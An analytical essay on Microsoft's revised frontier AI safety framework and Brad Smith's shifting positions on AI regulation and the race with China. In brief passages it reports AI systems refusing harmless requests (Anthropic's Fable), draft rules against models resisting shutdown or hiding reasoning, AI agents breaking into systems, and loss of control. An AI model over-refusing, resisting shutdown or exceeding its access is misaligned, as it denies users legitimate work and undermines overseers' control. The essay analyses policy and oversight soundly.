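Microsoft loosened the framework more clearly by ending the six-monthly deeper assessments. It still repeats the screening tests every six months, and a material change such as significant fine-tuning still requires a new deeper assessment. But a model can become more dangerous in practice when outsiders discover better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Under the old schedule, Microsoft would have had to look for such developments regularly, whereas now someone has to notice them first.

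The two added capabilities extend the framework, but so far they are mostly a plan. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for this and what level of risk to accept, so there is no description of a "high" model to compare a real one against. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a public consultation, opened in September 2026, on a code of conduct for Microsoft's in-house models. The draft would bar them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). Even with these rules, Microsoft would need a threshold to decide whether a model that sometimes broke them was fit for release.

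The transparency report describes the revision as a clarification whose changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", but that is hard to reconcile with the new schedule. If practice stayed the same, either Microsoft still repeats the deeper assessments every six months but no longer promises to, or it was not repeating them that often before. In September 2026 the company was still linking to the February version as its current framework.

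### Where the race comes in

The 2026 text contains no reference to China or any rival company, and no clause that lets Microsoft relax its safeguards because a competitor has moved first. By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy of May 2025 contained a similar provision. Anthropic later dropped its unilateral pause commitments, in February 2026.

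Competition could still affect Microsoft's ratings indirectly. When assessors rate a model, they consider how much it adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1. For example, a Microsoft model that could help a science graduate make a known toxin might earn a "high" rating because it offers a meaningful uplift over textbooks and search engines. If a rival then released an open-weight model that gave the same help, the assessors could conclude that Microsoft's model added little and rate it "medium" or even "low". This is an inference from the framework's wording, and Microsoft has not described such a case.

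Rating models this way is defensible, because holding back one more model prevents little harm if anyone can already download the same dangerous help. But if every developer reasons like this, each release makes the next one look safer, and the least careful company sets the standard. Stelling and colleagues note that researchers have raised this concern about relative standards generally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Microsoft contributes, warns that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework when Stelling and colleagues wrote, but their open models could still become part of Microsoft's baseline.

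The effect should be weaker for autonomy. The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks mostly depend on uplift, but those for autonomy describe what a model can do, such as work for days, regardless of what rival models can do.

The 2025 version took competitors' models into account even earlier. It defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. Read literally, this meant that a Microsoft model that only matched another company's best model would not need a deeper assessment. The 2026 version drops the definition without replacing it, which removes the loophole but leaves Microsoft to judge what counts as a frontier capability.

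Executive officers must be satisfied that a model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk, but the framework does not specify which benefits count. An executive who believed that an American lead abroad was vital could count that lead as a benefit. There is no evidence that anyone at Microsoft has done so, and the model would still have to be rated medium risk or below.

Microsoft's security commitments also leave a gap that should worry anyone who takes the race with China seriously. For models rated high, Microsoft promises security against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", but not against foreign intelligence services, the obvious thieves in a contest between states. It reserves its strongest protections for models rated critical and says these protections still need further work.

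### Which models it covers

The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself. The 2026 version applies to another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that.

OpenAI's models, which power many of Microsoft's products, are therefore normally outside Microsoft's framework. OpenAI tests them under its own policies, including its own Frontier Governance Framework, and as of 2025 the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board then reviewed them. The same rule probably excludes Cowork 1, if Microsoft based it on an outside model. Microsoft's broader responsible AI programme still applies to such products. Copilot Cowork, for example, went through a "Sensitive Use" review, an internal check on high-impact uses, before its release. But the promise to pause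 development if a risk proves unmanageable covers only a small part of the advanced AI that Microsoft sells.

### Outside scores and Microsoft's record

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Microsoft scored 18 percent, the median, while Anthropic led with 34 percent and OpenAI followed with 33 percent. These standards are demanding for a young field, and a company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would still have scored only 54 percent. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so they could be unfair to a company that does more than it publishes.

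Microsoft did best on explaining who makes which decisions. It had the top score for describing its governance and for involving internal auditors, but scored only 10 percent for external audit. Its weakest area was identifying risks, where its score of 7 percent tied for the lowest of the twelve.

The details that Stelling and colleagues quote match the 2025 version, so their scores are partly out of date. The revision adds risk modelling and open-ended testing for unknown dangers, so it would probably score better on identifying risks. But the high score for governance was based partly on six-monthly reviews that Microsoft has since dropped.

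Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification along with its evaluations. In June 2026, when MAI-Thinking-1 was in private preview, Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* rated none of the tracked capabilities and referred readers to the technical report for safety results. That report has chapters on internal safety tests and on attacks by internal and independent testers. But a customer choosing a model is more likely to read a short card than a technical report of more than a hundred pages, and a rating for each capability would take only a few lines.

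In the transparency report, Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. It also has testing agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. The review counts show a large programme but give little indication of how strict the reviews are. The number of releases that reviewers delayed or refused would be more informative.

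In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The trial was small and took place in 2022, before the White House commitments and the framework. Microsoft at first denied the report, then confirmed it.

Microsoft's transparency report describes a more recent failure, this time in security. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

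## Whether winning the race means fewer safety rules

Microsoft wrote its own framework and can loosen it wherever the law sets no minimum, so it matters which laws the company wants. In January 2025 Smith seemed to want few, writing in Microsoft's post on the race that America should not let "heavy-handed regulations" slow its companies.

In context, the sentence is narrower than it sounds. Smith next asked for a "pragmatic export control policy", and ten days later the Biden administration announced the caps on chip exports, which he opposed through the spring. He named no safety law that he wanted to stop or repeal. Earlier in the post he praised democracies' growing cooperation on regulation, and he urged Trump to build on the best of the previous four years' AI diplomacy, including the G7's work.

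President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Smith praised Trump's own 2019 AI order but did not defend Biden's, although sixteen months earlier he had asked Congress for much stricter rules.

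### What Smith asked for in 2023

Smith (2023) endorsed a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for an independent body to license frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. In this written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that September, titled *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, he suggested that a developer might have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous abilities, and let inside and outside experts test the model before release. He said the risks were too important to leave to "self-regulation alone".

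He also wanted the law to require "safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure such as a power grid. His model was the lift brake. Elisha Otis developed it to catch the car if the cable failed, and city building codes soon required it. Regulators would first decide which AI systems needed a brake. Developers would add a means of detecting unintended behaviour and switching the system off, and operators would have to test this brake regularly and prove that they could use it. These systems would run only in licensed data centres, so that the cloud provider could step in if the first brake failed.

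Smith wanted no new legislation for most AI. A bank that uses AI to judge mortgage applications must already obey the law against racial discrimination, and he thought regulators should enforce that law. In the same testimony, he argued that countries gain most by adopting a technology quickly. His example was the printing press, which a German invented but the Dutch and English used most. He was already making this argument in 2023, and he saw no conflict between it and licensing.

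The plan would also have suited Microsoft. Developers of highly capable models would have had to use licensed clouds, and Microsoft owns one of the few clouds that could easily have met the conditions. Smith acknowledged that Congress would have to consider the effect on open-source developers, who might struggle to get a licence. In 2023, Microsoft could therefore ask for strict rules with little harm to its own business, though none of this makes licensing a bad idea.

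Smith and Microsoft took a similar position with other governments that year. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), Microsoft said the EU's draft AI Act would be "an important benchmark". In October, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for frontier models. In a November interview with the Canadian Press, published in Global News' *AI not an immediate existential threat but ‘safety brakes’ needed*, Smith said he saw no existential threat to humanity "over the next decade" but wanted an off switch anyway, to solve the problem before it arrived. He was also more supportive of voluntary measures than he had been in the Senate, and said a shared voluntary code would help countries move faster and more carefully.

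### Lobbying against state laws

Smith's requests to Washington in 2025 were mostly about growth. Safety law was not among the three main themes of his Senate testimony that May.

The same month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to enact the ban. But Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, publicly warned that going without regulation would hold the field back, according to the Guardian. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

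A company that sells the same service in fifty states has good reason to want one set of rules. Smith often cites aviation, where a regulator certifies an aircraft once and other countries accept the certificate. But the 2025 ban included no equivalent of that certificate. It would have removed state rules without putting a federal safety rule in their place, which is hard to reconcile with licensing frontier models. It would also have weakened Microsoft's framework, whose scope now depends partly on the laws of California and New York.

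### What he said in 2026

In February 2026 Smith told a summit in India that AI companies know the right thing to do while governments debate legislation. Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*, reported that he was talking about areas such as child safety and the future of work. The remark therefore does not contradict his support for licensing frontier models, but it is harder to reconcile with another part of his 2023 testimony, in which he asked Congress to make sure AI complied with legal protections for consumers and citizens, and listed the needs of children among those protections.

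By May his emphasis had changed. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected users. Smith discussed it in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of his podcast Tools and Weapons, with Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, who advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. Smith recalled that Vice President JD Vance had worried at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that regulation would slow America in its race with China. "That doesn't look quite the same today after Mythos," Smith said.

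He reasoned that the lack of rules had slowed things down. Americans had decided against requiring companies to submit frontier models to the government before release, thinking this would speed up innovation. As a result, Anthropic could not release what was perhaps the world's best model, partly because the White House had persuaded it to wait. No law specified what Anthropic had to do or when it would have done enough. Smith doubted that a system could last if it relied on people's good nature and on one government noticing each danger in time.

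His case gained support in June, when the Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. The department later pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* that Smith thought the government was right to act on Fable but had only one tool for doing so. He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

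The episode also damaged the export business that Smith had been promoting since January 2025. European politicians took it as a warning against relying on American technology, and one French politician compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Smith thought they had misread the shutdown, which was an attempt to take the model away from everyone, including Americans. But he conceded that foreigners would not buy American services unless they were confident that the supply would continue. In 2025 he had said that caps on chip exports made the United States look like an unreliable supplier. By July 2026 the lack of a proper safety law was having a similar effect, so his argument about winning the race had become a reason to pass one.

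### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026), it is one page long and sets no penalties or timeline. Nadella attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed on it, but Microsoft did not sign.

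It is unclear why Microsoft stayed out of the accord. The cost of complying was probably not the reason, because Microsoft's framework already provides for internal audit and board oversight. The company may have thought the accord too weak, but Smith called such pledges a good step two weeks later, and Microsoft could have signed while asking for a stronger agreement. Amazon stayed out too, and both companies sell other developers' models through their clouds, so one guess is that they saw the accord as a matter for the developers.

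### The proposals of October 2026

Smith was much more direct on the BBC's *Big Boss Interview*, released on 11 October. Constantin (2026), in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC*, reported that he thought voluntary pledges were no longer enough and wanted three things:

- a safety brake on any AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, held both by the company running the model and by the cloud it runs on;
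- a legal duty to report incidents, so that if an AI agent breaks into someone's systems, the victim finds out;
- an official check on frontier models before release, which he called the most important.

He was a little tentative on the third. In Constantin's account, he raised the question of whether government evaluators should approve models, and said we should think about how to apply what we know from other products. In 2023 he had supported licensing outright. He also wanted Britain to lead, because he considered its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models and because the US government is less suspicious of Britain than of the EU. But as Sunak had stressed to him in May, the institute is a technical body and not a regulator, so Britain would have to give it or some other body the power to refuse approval.

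Smith's best-known line from the interview was that washing machines and cartons of milk face more safety rules than AI. That is a bit unfair to the EU, California and New York, which already regulate frontier developers. The comparison also makes regulating AI look easier than it is. Inspectors can test milk because people agreed long ago which bacteria to look for and how many are too many. Microsoft has not worked out how to test a model for loss of control or how much of that risk to accept. A government evaluator would face the same problem, and until someone solves it, its approval could give the public more confidence than the tests justify.

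Two days later Smith repeated the message to reporters in Dublin, before another international summit. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that he urged governments and industry to "act with urgency", after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing.

### Microsoft and the calls to slow down

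By then several AI companies were discussing a slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities, a more drastic step than inspection. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for one so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI was beginning to help build better AI, and that this feedback loop could advance AI faster than outside evaluators could assess it.

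Nadella replied on 13 September that AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reported that he backed "deliberate pacing" and stronger safeguards. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026) reported that he also supported putting independent evaluators inside frontier developers and said that a handful of companies should not control the process. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reported that in October he called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI and told businesses deploying such AI not to rely only on the model makers' assurances.

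Slowing down would hurt Microsoft's business less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Microsoft earns much of its AI revenue by hosting models and building them into office software, and most of its customers have hardly begun to use the models that already exist. It also sells tools for controlling AI. Huxiu argued that before banks and hospitals deploy an AI agent, however capable, they want limits on what it may do, logs of what it did and a way to stop it. Microsoft hopes to supply all three.

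Smith's version of the race also leaves room for slower frontier development. If the winner is the country whose AI spreads furthest over ten or twenty years, a six-month delay in training a new model matters little, provided that existing models keep selling. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to decide the outcome would find the same delay terrifying. Even in Smith's version, a delay has risks, because Microsoft had estimated that Chinese models were less than six months behind American ones. A pause that China did not join could use up most of that lead, and American companies would then have to compete on price and trust.

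### One view, several audiences or a change of mind

Smith may have believed all along that governments should regulate everyday uses of AI lightly and the most dangerous models firmly. He said almost exactly this in his 2023 testimony. The January 2025 sentence was mainly about exports, and the remark in India was about child safety and jobs. In July 2026 he combined the two ideas, telling Fortune that the government should not be heavy-handed but should "have enough of a touch" to do what was needed.

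Smith's conduct in 2025 fits this explanation poorly. Anyone who thought frontier models needed a licence had good reason to say so when Trump was about to repeal the closest thing the country had to a licensing rule, and again when Congress was considering a ban on state laws. Smith did not say so in his January post or in the main themes of his May testimony. If the Financial Times was right, Microsoft's lobbyists were meanwhile working for the ban. He may still have believed in firm rules for severe risks, but he was not making much effort to get them.

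A more cynical explanation is that Smith tells each audience what it wants to hear. There is some evidence for this. In 2023 Microsoft praised the AI Act to Europeans, but in 2026, when Sunak criticised it, Smith added that it was "a couple hundred pages" long. He also told the BBC that the British were the best at testing. But on the main question his message has varied much more by year than by country. In 2023 he or his company asked for strong oversight in Washington, London and Ottawa within about three months. In 2026 he used his own podcast, recorded at Microsoft, to criticise the lack of American rules before he did so in Europe. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) then carried his BBC proposals to Fox Business's American audience.

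Who held power in Washington best explains the changes in Smith's message. He asked for licensing when senators of both parties were drafting it, spoke mostly of winning the race when a new president wanted to hear that, and returned to safety law once the same administration had begun holding models back. Companies' chief lobbyists usually work this way, since there is little point in asking for a law that nobody will pass. But it means he says the least in support of regulation at the times when his support would be most useful.

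Smith said that the argument about slowing down looked different after Mythos, and I see no reason to doubt him. But he had already argued for safety brakes and pre-release testing in 2023, so Mythos cannot have persuaded him of those. The duty to tell victims about rogue agents seems to be a response to newer dangers, but otherwise the change was in how urgently he asked.

The record is consistent with Smith having a fairly steady set of proposals that he promoted or set aside depending on the politics at the time, until Mythos and the summer's improvised restrictions made them pressing again.

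### The case against talking about a race

Some scholars think that calling AI a race is harmful whatever the speaker believes about safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric could do damage even if nobody was yet racing. People who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety, to treat public debate as a delay and to see cooperation with the other side as a mistake. If the other side hears the rhetoric and speeds up, the race becomes real. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American claims of a race with China to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence that China was taking part.

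Part of this does not apply to Smith, because he was describing a contest for customers, and China is plainly trying to sell technology abroad. Such a contest also leaves more room for cooperation on safety. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete under rules that both accept. In May 2026, Smith spoke approvingly of Sunak's decision to invite China to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where China and the United States signed the same declaration on AI risks.

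But listeners do not always distinguish between the two races. In his January post, Smith writes of a "fastest first mover", a country that must not slow down, and a rival that will lock up markets if it does. An official who wanted to scrap safety testing could accurately quote all of that in support. By Smith's own account, Vance made roughly that argument in Paris a month later. There is no sign that Vance got it from Smith, who was one of many people talking this way, but Smith did add to the pressure he later complained about.

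### Whether safety sells

Smith can reasonably reply that if customers prefer AI they can trust, safety helps America win, and a company that cuts corners will lose business. He suggested this in January 2025, when he said that trustworthy products and cooperation among democracies would give the United States a "compelling value proposition". Otis's lift is a good example, because its brake reassured passengers and helped make taller buildings practical.

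The reply works when a failure would harm the buyer and the buyer can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A passenger in a falling lift meets at least the first condition. So does a hospital whose AI agent might leak patient records, which is why it will pay for logs and access controls.

Customer demand for safety works much less well for the rare and severe harms that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance that a model helps someone cause a $1 trillion disaster, from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. The safeguard is worth $500 million a year to the world, but only $50,000 a year to a bank that would bear one ten-thousandth of the loss. If the safer model adds $500,000 to the bank's annual bill, the bank will choose the less safe model, and so will its competitors. These figures are invented, but the gap between the benefit to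 the world and the benefit to the bank would be large on almost any assumptions. The bank also can't see the benefit, because in nearly every year neither model contributes to a disaster.

Customers notice when a safeguard gets in their way. In July 2026 Nadella complained to Microsoft's engineers about how often Anthropic's Fable refused requests, and asked when they had last had a creation tool "that was so editorially controlled" (Quartz, 2026, citing remarks obtained by CNBC). He had a point, since Anthropic admitted that its new safeguards caught more harmless requests than the old ones. But Microsoft is about as well informed as an AI buyer can be, and it has helped write safety commitments for years. If its chief executive sees a safeguard mainly as a nuisance, most other customers are unlikely to pay extra for it.

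This is an argument for the kind of law Smith proposed in 2023 and again in October 2026. If every model on sale in a country has to pass the same test, careful developers no longer lose customers to careless ones, and Chinese companies that want to sell there have to pass too. The rule would be hard to enforce against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without buying anything.
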